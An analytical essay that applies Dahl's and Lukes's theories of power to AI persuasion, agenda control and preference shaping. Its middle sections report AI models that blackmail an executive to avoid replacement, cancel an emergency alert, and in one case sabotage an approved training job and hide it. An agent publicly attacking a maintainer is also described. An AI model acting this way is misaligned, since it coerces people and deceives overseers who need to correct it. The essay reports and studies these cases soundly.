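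Even with the scope fixed, p₂ can be hard to estimate. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence on the Senate, using votes from 1946 to 1954. They had no systematic record of what the senators did before each vote, which led to what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who only guessed how the majority would vote, and then voted with it, would have ranked near the top.

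AI systems raise the same problem. A chatbot that tells its users what they already think will have many users who agree with it. If a shopping assistant predicts purchases well, people may follow nearly all its recommendations, though they would have bought most of those things anyway.

### Debaters, fundraisers and AI

Experimenters can deal with chameleons by randomly choosing who hears an argument, because the people who don't hear it show what would have happened without it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

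The first three experiments concerned ten British policy issues. Participants rated their attitudes from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than AI's, even though they had prepared, practised and been offered cash bonuses. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI did.

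A shift in attitude is not yet a response in Dahl's sense, since a person can move 14 points on a scale and do nothing about it. The fourth experiment came closer to measuring such a response, because each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. It used canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

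| | AI | Canvassers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Speed and a large stock of information | Professional experience of fundraising |
| Means | Messages with concrete facts about what donations achieve | Their own appeals |
| Scope | Giving away some of a £1 bonus | The same |
| Increase in average donation over the control group | 21.3p | 6.6p |

The bottom row gives amounts of money, which can be converted to M by considering one of the hundred pennies, chosen at random. The probability that a participant gives it away is 0.213 higher after talking to the AI than after the control conversation, and 0.066 higher after talking to a canvasser. With the scope defined this way, the AI had more than three times as much power as the canvassers.

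The gap is smaller if the scope is giving anything at all. The share of people who donated was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so the two values of M differ by 0.06, since both subtract the same p₂. Much of the AI's advantage came from getting donors to give more rather than from getting more people to donate. As Dahl would have expected, neither figure is the single true measure of the gap.

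The experiment also provides evidence about the base of the AI's power. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some AI persuaders to messages about as short and as slow as the debaters'. Without the restriction, the AI wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the study doesn't show which mattered more, but it does suggest that slowing the AI down could reduce this kind of power without making the AI less intelligent.

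When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the people from the donation experiment received a new £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The AI had power over one small decision, made shortly after a ten-minute conversation that people were paid to have. Outside an experiment, the hard part may be getting people to have the conversation at all, which is Dahl's condition about connection.

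M also leaves out what A gives up in order to influence B. Riker mentions that the economist John Harsanyi modified Dahl's definition to include these opportunity costs. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and those in the third experiment had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. With enough computers, an AI could hold that many in an afternoon. Two persuaders with the same M per conversation can therefore reach vastly different numbers of people.

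None of this is evidence that AI systems *seek* power over people, because the researchers told the AI what to argue for. It would presumably have tried to talk people out of donating if they had asked it to. Judged by whose wishes the outcome followed, the power belonged mostly to the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss how persuasive AI could strengthen the organisations that use it, or the companies that decide what their models will argue for.

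### Models that threaten an executive

Other experiments test whether AI systems try to get power over people without being asked. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, it was instructed to serve American interests. It then learned from emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that Johnson was having an affair.

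The researchers deliberately left Alex few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it resorted to blackmail. In another version, they gave the model no goal, and its replacement shared its priorities. The table shows some of the results.

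| Model | Replacement by a system with different goals | Replacement by a system with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the models weren't using blackmail for its own sake. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent, which is a big improvement but not very reassuring given that the instruction was explicit.

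Blackmail is a clear attempt at power over a person, because it works only if the executive does what the blackmailer wants. The experiment therefore supports the premise that people will get in the way, which is one of the premises that could take the risk argument from seeking power to seeking power over people. Many models tried to blackmail the person who was about to switch them off. But the researchers had made him an obstacle and removed the other options, much as the designers of the hide-and-seek game made the two teams opponents. Anthropic also acknowledges that putting the affair and the replacement side by side may have nudged the models towards using everything they had read.

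Some of the harmful behavior in the study was not an attempt at power over someone. In a far-fetched variant, Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models included in the results cancelled it more than half the time. Letting the executive die overcomes his resistance, but it doesn't get him to do anything.

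### What a threat rate leaves out

These percentages, such as the 96 per cent rate, are the probability that the model makes a threat. They don't measure M, which is how much more likely the executive is to call off the replacement if the model threatens him. The executive is fictional, and a real one might give in. He might also confess to his wife, or tell the security team to bring the shutdown forward, in which case the model's power over him would be negative.

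In Dahl's example, his power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98 whether he threatens every student he teaches or never threatens anyone. How often he makes threats is evidence about what sort of professor he is, but not about how much Jones fears failing.

Anyone assessing the danger needs both figures. If *a* is the probability that a system makes an attempt in some situation, then its presence in that situation raises the chance of the response, on average, by:

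*a* × M

Suppose one model makes threats in 96 per cent of cases but has an M of only 0.05. On average, it raises its chance of getting its way by about 5 percentage points. Another makes threats in 1 per cent of cases and has an M of 0.9. Its average effect is under 1 point, though anyone it threatened would probably comply. Hackenburg and colleagues set *a* close to 1 by instructing the AI to persuade, then estimated M. Anthropic estimated *a* but had no way to estimate M. Multiplying a figure from one study by a figure from the other would make no sense, because Dahl's measure is tied to particular means and responses, and a chat about a charity differs from blackmail in both.

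*a* is also not a fixed property of a model. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) ran 3,000 trials with four models, varying how the instructions described the relationship between the AI and the people it worked with while keeping its goals the same. Changing this description reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's coercive responses from 41.5 to 19.0 per cent. How a model interprets its situation may also matter. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being evaluated.

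An earlier benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, has a similar limitation. Pan and colleagues released it in 2023 as a set of 134 text-based adventure games in which an AI chooses what a character does. Language models labelled the scenes for power-seeking and various kinds of harm. Researchers could use the labels to compare how readily different agents sought power within a story, but not to measure how much power an agent would have over anyone outside it. Agents were also far less capable then, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

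### Newer models and a real dispute

The blackmail figures no longer describe current models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never blackmail in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also found no blackmail by newer models from several developers in a small replication, but concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

The significance of a low misbehaviour rate depends on how the developer achieved it. In a more technical post, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training a model on examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios very like the test ones. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22 to 15 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the responses also discussed the AI's values. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on unfamiliar tests.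 Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original tests and better on others. A low rate after this second kind of training is much better evidence that the model's disposition has changed.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, the AI worked on a fictional research project whose team approved an experiment despite the AI's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one run it swapped a file so that the training job appeared to succeed while making none of the intended changes, and it admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Eleven other models hid their interference only once between them, though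 most sometimes interfered openly.

This behaviour is closer to power despite people than to power over them, because Gemini overrode the team's decision without getting anyone to change it. The results come from a deliberate search for bad behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how common it is, but they show that a model could score zero for blackmail and still override people by other means.

At least one AI agent has put pressure on a real person. Willison (2026) recounts that an agent submitted a minor improvement to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, turned the submission down, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. We can't estimate M from a single incident, but we could by comparing how often maintainers change their minds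 with and without such a post. I wouldn't be surprised if M turned out to be negative.

### Power that nobody needs to use

Experiments of this kind observe power that somebody exercises. An agent may also hold power that it never uses, and counting its acts is a bad way to find that power. Suppose an AI controls a hospital's electricity and wants its contract renewed, which the hospital's board decides every year. If the AI makes no threats, the board still renews 90 per cent of the time, because its members are afraid of what might happen otherwise. Threats raise the rate to 95 per cent, so the M of a threat is only 0.05. But if the AI didn't care about the contract, and the board knew it, the board would renew only 30 per cent of the time.

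Dahl later changed his definition to cover such cases. Baldwin explains in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that from 1976 the definition referred to A's preferences leading to a change in B's behaviour, so it included what the political scientist Carl Friedrich had called "the rule of anticipated reactions". Under this definition, we compare what the board does when the AI wants a renewal with what it does when the AI doesn't care. The difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the AI has this power even though it has sent no emails.

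Another reply is to consider the most effective act available, rather than the one somebody chose. Riker describes a definition by the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, who equated A's power over B at a given time with the strongest effect of any act A could perform then. By that standard, Dahl has great power over Jones even if he only ever asks politely. Experimenters can get closer to measuring this by telling a model to try as hard as it can, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Their result is a minimum for the people and situation they studied, since a better prompt or a longer conversation might have worked better. A blackmail rate doesn't provide such a minimum, and a rate of zero may only mean that the model is well behaved.

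Strict empiricists may object that nobody can observe acts that never happen. Dahl ended his paper with an imaginary dialogue about a similar worry. One speaker proposes giving up the general concept of power because the data for it so rarely exist. The other replies that the concept is still useful as a standard, because researchers can use it to see what is wrong with the measures they have to settle for. The same seems true for AI, where a threat rate is a good statistic as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of power.

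### Intention and harm

Lukes objected in 2015 that Dahl's concept was too broad because it included accidental influence. Baldwin answers that "get" implies a purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. This is a fair point about Dahl's definition in words, but Lukes's objection still applies to Dahl's measure, M, because Dahl wrote that M was independent of A's intent. For example, when a man faints in the road and makes drivers brake, M is close to 1.

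Defining power as getting people to do what they otherwise would not leaves out whether the effect was intended. That omission looks like a defect when the definition is applied to people, but it is partly an advantage for AI, because researchers can measure what a system gets people to do without first settling whether it intends anything. They still have to investigate separately whether the effect serves the system's objective. For example, a pricing system that drives customers away by mistake has a large effect on them that doesn't serve its objective.

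M also doesn't measure whether the response is good for B. In 1974, Lukes made harm to B's interests part of the definition of power. Baldwin reports that Lukes withdrew this in 2005, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as examples of power that could benefit the people subject to it. Dahl kept the two ideas apart because separate definitions still let people say everything they want to say about power and interests. An AI that persuades patients to take their medicine could have the same M as one that persuades them to hand over their savings. A risk argument therefore has to show both that AI systems will be able to get people to do things and that people will be worse off as a result.

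An agent can also hurt people without getting them to do anything. In Shambaugh's account of the matplotlib affair, a news outlet covering the story attributed words to him that he had never written, apparently because another AI had made them up. That harm didn't depend on whether he accepted the agent's code.

The sociologist Georg Karlsson defined power in a way that covers this kind. As Riker explains it, A's power over B is the difference between the best and the worst that A can do to B. An AI with sole control of a hospital's electricity has a lot of power in Karlsson's sense, even if the staff would never give in to a threat and its M is zero.

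Riker adds that being able to punish people can reduce one's control over what happens, because others may form coalitions against anyone who seems able to punish them. A hospital afraid of its AI might buy a generator, which would leave the AI with less power of both kinds.

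## Deciding which options people consider

Agenda control is power exercised by deciding which issues or options come up for decision. A hospital board may fear its AI, but it can buy a generator only if somebody proposes one. If the AI prepares the papers for the board's meetings and leaves generators out, the members may never vote on the question, even though nobody has threatened them or changed their minds. Agenda control is hard to detect by watching decisions, and political scientists argued for decades about how else to look for it.

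### From New Haven to Gary

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied influence in New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin describes it, he examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and counted people as influential if they got proposals adopted. Different people were most influential in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

A year later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl had seen only one side of power. People can also work to sustain values and rules of procedure that keep some issues from ever becoming public. Bachrach and Baratz argued that when people do this very well, no decision on any specific issue shows it. Stone (2006) describes their position as a third way between the "pluralists", who like Dahl found power widely spread, and the "elitists", who found it concentrated.

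One of their examples concerns New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, and a citizens' commission on redevelopment. The commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed Lee's, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. But Dahl also wrote that Lee was very good at estimating what the commission would accept, so the lack of vetoes could also mean that the commission was so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose.

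An AI reviewer could leave the same record. Suppose a company has an AI check every project proposal, and it approves all of them for a year. The AI may approve anything it is given, or staff may have learned what it rejects and stopped writing such proposals. The company could find out by suspending the reviews in half its departments and seeing whether their proposals change.

*Power: A Radical View* (Lukes, 1974) describes a 1971 book on air pollution in which Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up for years, without the company having to do anything. One campaigner remembered executives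 who would agree that pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and wished there had been a fight. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power.

One objection is that people in Gary may have cared more about their jobs than about clean air. Lukes thinks they would have preferred not to be poisoned, assuming that clean air did not mean unemployment. Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker who expects pollution controls to close the mill may keep quiet about the smoke because he has decided his job matters more. In that case, his silence isn't evidence that anyone suppressed the issue.

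This is a good objection to reading a hidden wish for clean air into people's silence, but it doesn't show that the companies lacked power, since they could bring up the trade-off themselves. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the same part of Indiana, who said in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman and mention that "we could move this operation", and the rules would go unenforced. East Chicago doesn't settle the question either, because a city with several steel companies has less to fear from losing one.

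### Whether agenda control needs a new concept

Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 definition of power already covered agenda control. If A gets a council not to discuss something it otherwise would have discussed, A has power over the council in Dahl's sense. Bachrach and Baratz never cited the 1957 paper, and they criticised only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. Even Lukes conceded in 2015 that the definition includes agenda control. Baldwin also points out that Dahl, whom many scholars accuse of a one-dimensional view of power, once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence.

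He seems to be right about the definition, but Dahl's 1957 *measure*, which compares what B does with and without an act by A, doesn't fit every case. It works for the AI that prepares the board's papers. If the board would buy a generator half the time when the papers mention one, but only 5 per cent of the time when the AI leaves it out, the omission makes the board 45 percentage points less likely to buy. The measure doesn't work for US Steel, which on Crenson's account did nothing. For that case we need Dahl's 1976 version, which concerns A's preferences, so we have to ask what Gary would have done if everyone had known that US Steel didn't mind pollution controls.

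### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

Someone who controls an agenda may not need to leave anything out. Suppose three members of a school board must spend a grant on art, books or computers. Their preferences are:

- First member: art > books > computers
- Second member: books > computers > art
- Third member: computers > art > books

Two of the three board members prefer art to books, two prefer books to computers, and two prefer computers to art. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whatever the board chooses, two members would have preferred something else. The chair decides which two options the board votes on first. The board then votes between the winner and the remaining option.

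| First vote | Second vote | Winner | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books beat computers | Art against books | Art | Computers |
| Computers beat art | Books against computers | Books | Art |
| Art beats books | Computers against art | Computers | Books |

If members simply vote for what they prefer, the option that enters last always wins. The chair can therefore get any of the three results without hiding anything or changing what anyone wants.

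Members may do better by looking ahead. In the first row, the second member likes art least and can see that it would beat books. She therefore votes for computers in the first vote, although she prefers books, and computers then beat art. This spoils the chair's plan, but all three options still appear in the last column, so a chair who expects the members to look ahead can get any of them by picking the right row.

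Changing the order of the votes works only because the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the third member's ranking were art > computers > books, art would beat each of the others by two votes to one and would win whatever the order of the votes. The chair could then stop art only by leaving it off the list, in which case books would win.

An AI that schedules a board's votes would have the chair's power. If it also handles the members' email, it may know their preferences better than most chairs do. But someone choosing alone doesn't usually have preferences that form a cycle, so if the order of a list affects her choice, it is probably because she looks mainly at the top.

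### What drops out along the way

AI systems now do much of the work that comes before a choice, and each kind of work can leave out options in a different way.

| Task | What goes in | What may drop out | What the person sees | One way to detect an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and ranking | A whole catalogue | Items that match the query badly or rank low | The first page or so | Plant an item known to be good and see where it appears |
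| Summarising | Comments, reviews or reports | Views that few people hold | A short list of themes | Ask the people who wrote the comments whether the summary covers them |
| Drafting | Notes and instructions | Points the user didn't think to ask for | A finished document | Have someone list the points it needs before reading it |
| Planning | Possible courses of action | Plans rejected early on | A few proposals | Compare them with plans that somebody made independently |

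All these checks use something from outside the output, because the output alone doesn't show that an option is missing. Asking the AI what it left out may also help, but only if it kept track and answers honestly.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries represent minority opinions. It collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI changes life, and asked people whether theirs was a minority view. Every model tested represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The order in which a model receives comments can also affect its summary, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

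*When Models Disagree* (2026) proposes having several models analyse the same comments and treating their disagreements as a sign that something may be missing. It tests this on 1,260 public comments about what American shops must stock to accept food benefits. The method should catch a view that only one model omits. It is less useful when all the models share a bias, as they did in the test on minority opinions, because models that omit the same view won't disagree about it.

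People rarely check AI-written summaries for themselves. Google now puts one, called an AI Overview, above many search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits to those without. They very rarely clicked on the sources the Overview cited.

Part of that difference could be due to the kinds of question that produce Overviews, but a randomised experiment found a difference in the same direction. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes it as a two-week study of 1,000 users by Agarwal and Sen. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the experiment found 38 per cent fewer clicks on ordinary search results and no gain in satisfaction. Most readers therefore won't find out if an Overview leaves out something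 important, though this evidence doesn't show that such omissions occur.

### Putting some options first

The best experiment for separating order from persuasion is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Without any promotion, people should have chosen a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column gives the average share of the books people named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

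| Promotion of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| A chatbot argued for them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

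Ranking books near the top of the search results had no detectable effect. Showing them first in the chat raised their share by about 7 points above chance, and arguing for them raised it by about 41. In this setting, order was a weak form of power compared with persuasion. But almost nobody noticed the order, and a shift of 7 points across millions of purchases would be worth a lot to a seller. Participants could also swipe to the other books, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the chatbot left those books out.

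An assistant can narrow people's choices without anyone intending it. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in and around New York to pick an event from a catalogue of about 4,000, with a chance of winning real tickets. Some had menus and a search box, some had an AI chat, and some had both. The menus showed that the catalogue had three categories: music, sports, and arts and theatre. People with menus explored 1.87 of these on average, while people with only the chat explored 1.10. One chat user asked for "food related events", which the catalogue didn't have. Chat users also chose one of the first ten events they saw more often than people with menus did (63 per cent compared with 49 per cent).

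The narrowing mainly hurt people who had arrived with no particular event in mind. In this group, chat users valued their chosen event at about $16 less than menu users did, though the exact figure is uncertain because only about a third of participants were in the group. People who were looking for something specific did just as well with the chat, and people who had both tools did no worse than those with menus alone. The AI wasn't steering anyone; chat users could ask for anything but didn't know which events were available.

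### When the AI makes the choice

Someone who shops through an AI agent may see only the product it picks. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a mock shopping site that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the positions and varied prices, ratings and labels. Their estimates imply that, of two identical products in the same column, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose the upper one. The figure was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. In some categories, the agents never chose certain brands.

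The site's owner therefore has some agenda control over the agent, and through it over a customer who may never see the page. But the owner would need to know which agent was visiting, because models favour different positions. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude the two in the middle, while an update to Gemini reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which used lists of three products, found that agents were 16 to 37 percentage points less likely to choose a product when it was listed first, although the smallest of these effects wasn't statistically significant. All these models are now old, and their successors probably have different biases.

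In a simulated market called *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents that received more search results tended to make worse choices for their customers. Most contacted only a few of the businesses they found, and they tended to accept early proposals.

Employers who use AI to screen job applicants have a similar problem, because they may interview only the people it recommends. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that four models comparing two résumés were all more likely to pick the stronger one if it came second. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) built a set of résumés with a known correct ranking and found that many models couldn't consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. An outside auditor could use both methods, changing the order of the résumés or planting a strong candidate, without knowing how the system works.

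*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that AI screeners favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI over equally qualified candidates who didn't. This bias is more troubling for anyone worried about AI gaining power. The paper reports that it can change who sits on decision-making bodies, and therefore how they decide about delegating work to AI. An organisation could gradually hand over more decisions to AI even if nobody argued for it and the screener had no such aim.

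These studies are much better evidence that AI systems can have agenda control than that they would seek it. Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to promote the sponsored books, and the other biases look like by-products of how the systems work. There is also far more evidence about ordering options than about omitting them, and very little about drafting or planning, where a missing option might matter most.

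### Filters that people control

Filtering can also make people more powerful. Few people have time to read 4,000 event listings, so a menu that shows only Friday's concerts helps them get what they want.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, show that people can make better decisions when an AI narrows their options. Their 1,600 participants played a game in which they chose which burning square of a forest to put out each turn. An AI scored the possible moves and let the player choose only among those that scored close enough to the best. At the best cutoff, players did about 30 per cent better than people playing without the AI. They also did about 2 per cent better than the AI alone, so most of the gain came from the AI's judgement and a little from the players' own.

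The game showed forbidden squares as faded, so the players could see them but couldn't choose them. This did the players little harm because the AI scored moves by their own goal of saving the forest. If it had secretly given extra weight to a sponsor's trees, the same interface would have made the players work partly for the sponsor. They might have noticed good moves fading out, but they couldn't have done anything about it.

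People need to be able to both see a filter and change it. Allu and Kagan's chat users could change their requests as often as they liked, but they couldn't see what they were missing. The book buyers who saw sponsored titles first couldn't see or change the rule that ordered the list.

A menu limited to Friday's concerts adds to a user's power to achieve her goals, because its results change when she wants something else and she can widen it if she suspects it leaves out something good. If the results would also change whenever the provider wanted something else, and she couldn't tell, then the provider has some power over her choice, or the AI does if it sets the filter for its own purposes.

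The hospital board could protect itself fairly easily by letting any member add an item to the agenda. That would deal with the missing generator, if somebody thought of it. It wouldn't help the school board, whose members already have every option in front of them. They would do better to draw the order of votes by lot.

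## Shaping what people believe and want

Suppose any member of the hospital board can add an item to the agenda, so the AI can no longer keep generators off it. The board may still never discuss generators, because the AI's monthly reports have convinced everyone that power cuts no longer happen. This is preference shaping, which means exercising power by influencing what people believe and want, so that no conflict arises. The AI hasn't threatened the members or hidden an option from them.

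### Lukes's third dimension

Lukes called shaping what people believe and want the third dimension of power. The first two were winning open disputes and controlling the agenda. He was responding to Bachrach and Baratz, who had conceded under pressure from critics that researchers who find no conflict, open or concealed, must assume that people genuinely agree. Lukes asked why researchers should rule out the possibility that power had been used "to secure consent and thus prevent conflict from arising".

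If Lukes is right, a lack of complaint doesn't show that power is absent. The hospital board would be equally content whether it didn't need a generator or the AI had talked it out of wanting one. That is hard to deny, but Lukes also makes the much bolder claim that power is "at its most effective when least observable". The first claim doesn't establish the second, because a lack of complaint could be ambiguous even if hidden power were usually weak.

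Preference shaping can grow out of more visible kinds of power. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of coal mining in the Appalachians, where mine owners and miners at first fought openly. The side that wins such fights can then control the agenda, and may eventually be able to count on the losers to comply without conflict. The miners eventually acquiesced. Their earlier resistance is useful evidence of preference shaping, because when people say they no longer want something they once fought hard for, reconsideration alone probably doesn't explain the change.

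### Whether power has to harm anyone

By 2005 Lukes no longer held that power over people must harm them. He also admitted that his 1974 book was narrower than its title suggested. It was about how the powerful secure the compliance of people they dominate, and he now wrote that domination was "only one species of power".

Dahl and Baldwin would leave interests out of the definition of power. Baldwin points out that in 2005 Lukes still required power to benefit whoever holds it, which makes it awkward to analyse Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, or parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college. Baldwin also cites the sociologist Marion Levy, who warned that anything included in a definition becomes true by definition, so nobody could discover that power does harm if it were defined as harmful.

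Lukes replied in 2015 that if we need the concept of interests to understand power, we may have to face the difficulties it brings. Lukes and Haglund argue that we do need it, because one agent has more power overall than another if it can bring about more significant outcomes, and the most natural way to judge significance is by the effect on people's interests. This is a good reason to consider interests when comparing agents' power, but it doesn't require including them in the definition of power. Dahl and Baldwin seem to me to have the stronger argument.

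Anyone arguing that AI poses a risk has to say when people are worse off, and the usual way to find out what is good for people is to ask them. That method is unreliable if somebody has already influenced their answers.

Dowding suggests two ways to identify interests that people don't recognise, which Lukes and Haglund describe and accept as far as they go. The first concerns false beliefs. Somebody may oppose nuclear power because scientists have wrongly told her it is dangerous, and she might support it if she knew the facts. The second concerns missing opportunities. People in Gary may have put up with dirty air because local pollution controls would have led to job losses, but nationwide controls might have given them clean air without putting their town at a disadvantage. In both cases, we can ask what people would choose if they knew more or had better options, without claiming to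 know their true desires.

This approach works well for the hospital board, whose members would presumably want a generator if they knew how often the power failed. It doesn't help much when someone's tastes have changed but they have accurate beliefs and plenty of options. Lukes also conceded in 2005 that everyone has several interests, which can conflict. A man who votes for a party that will raise his taxes may have been misled about the taxes, or he may care more about something else.

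### Telling shaped wants from agreement

People may keep quiet for many reasons. Lukes reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of explanations for why subordinate people don't rebel all the time, and agrees with the last one, "All of the above".

The political scientist James Scott thought the premise was mistaken, because subordinate people resist constantly but conceal it. His 1990 book, which drew on studies of slavery, serfdom and untouchability, argued that people act as though they consent in front of the powerful but voice their dissent among themselves, often through religion and ritual. If Scott is right, there may be much less preference shaping than Lukes supposed, because apparent consent is often fear and pretence. Lukes accepts that hidden dissent is important but thinks it "highly unlikely" to be the whole story.

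The philosopher Jon Elster studied what he called adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they think they can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, without anyone persuading it. Elster denied that such preferences can result from power, while Lukes and Haglund list them among the ways power can shape what people want.

The disagreement may partly depend on why the owner of the grapes raised the vine. If she did it to keep foxes out, she used her power to stop them, and their change of taste was a side effect. If she did it so that they would stop wanting grapes, she was shaping their preferences. The foxes end up with the same opinion of grapes either way. Similarly, people who lose their jobs to AI may come to say they never much liked working, whether or not anyone wanted them to think so.

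Another possibility is that people consent because they get enough in return. Lukes quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that a few individuals can be mistaken but that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". That seems too optimistic, given how long false medical beliefs were widely held, but it is a useful warning against assuming that satisfied people must be deluded.

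These explanations predict different things, so researchers can sometimes tell them apart.

| Why nobody complains | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| They are afraid to | They complain when they can do so anonymously |
| They have given up on the alternatives | They ask for an alternative once it becomes available |
| They get enough in return | They complain when the benefits shrink |
| Somebody has shaped what they believe or want | Their views drift back when the influence stops, or they disown them on learning where they came from |
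| They agree | None of these changes makes much difference |

The fourth test is the least reliable, because an influence that works very well may leave views that last. An adult who learned to love reading at school won't stop loving it when she hears that her teachers planned it. The best evidence would come from comparing people who were exposed to the influence with similar people who weren't, but this is difficult if everyone uses the same few AI systems.

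### An incentive to change the user

The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power over people are that people will get in the systems' way, have things the systems want, or be useful to them. Training adds another reason, because developers often reward a system for responses that people approve of, and approval depends partly on people's tastes and beliefs. A system can therefore earn more approval by giving people what they like or by changing what they like.

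Suppose an app shows a user one video a day for two days, choosing each time between a news report and a conspiracy video, and she rates each video out of 10. She starts as a sceptic, who gives news reports 5 and conspiracy videos 2. But if she watches a conspiracy video on the first day, she becomes a believer by the second, and gives conspiracy videos 10 and news reports 1.

| What the app shows | Her rating on day 1 | Her rating on day 2 | Total | Total if a sceptic rated both days | Total if a believer rated both days |
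|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, then news | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| News, then conspiracy | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Conspiracy, then news | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Conspiracy, then conspiracy | 2 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 20 |

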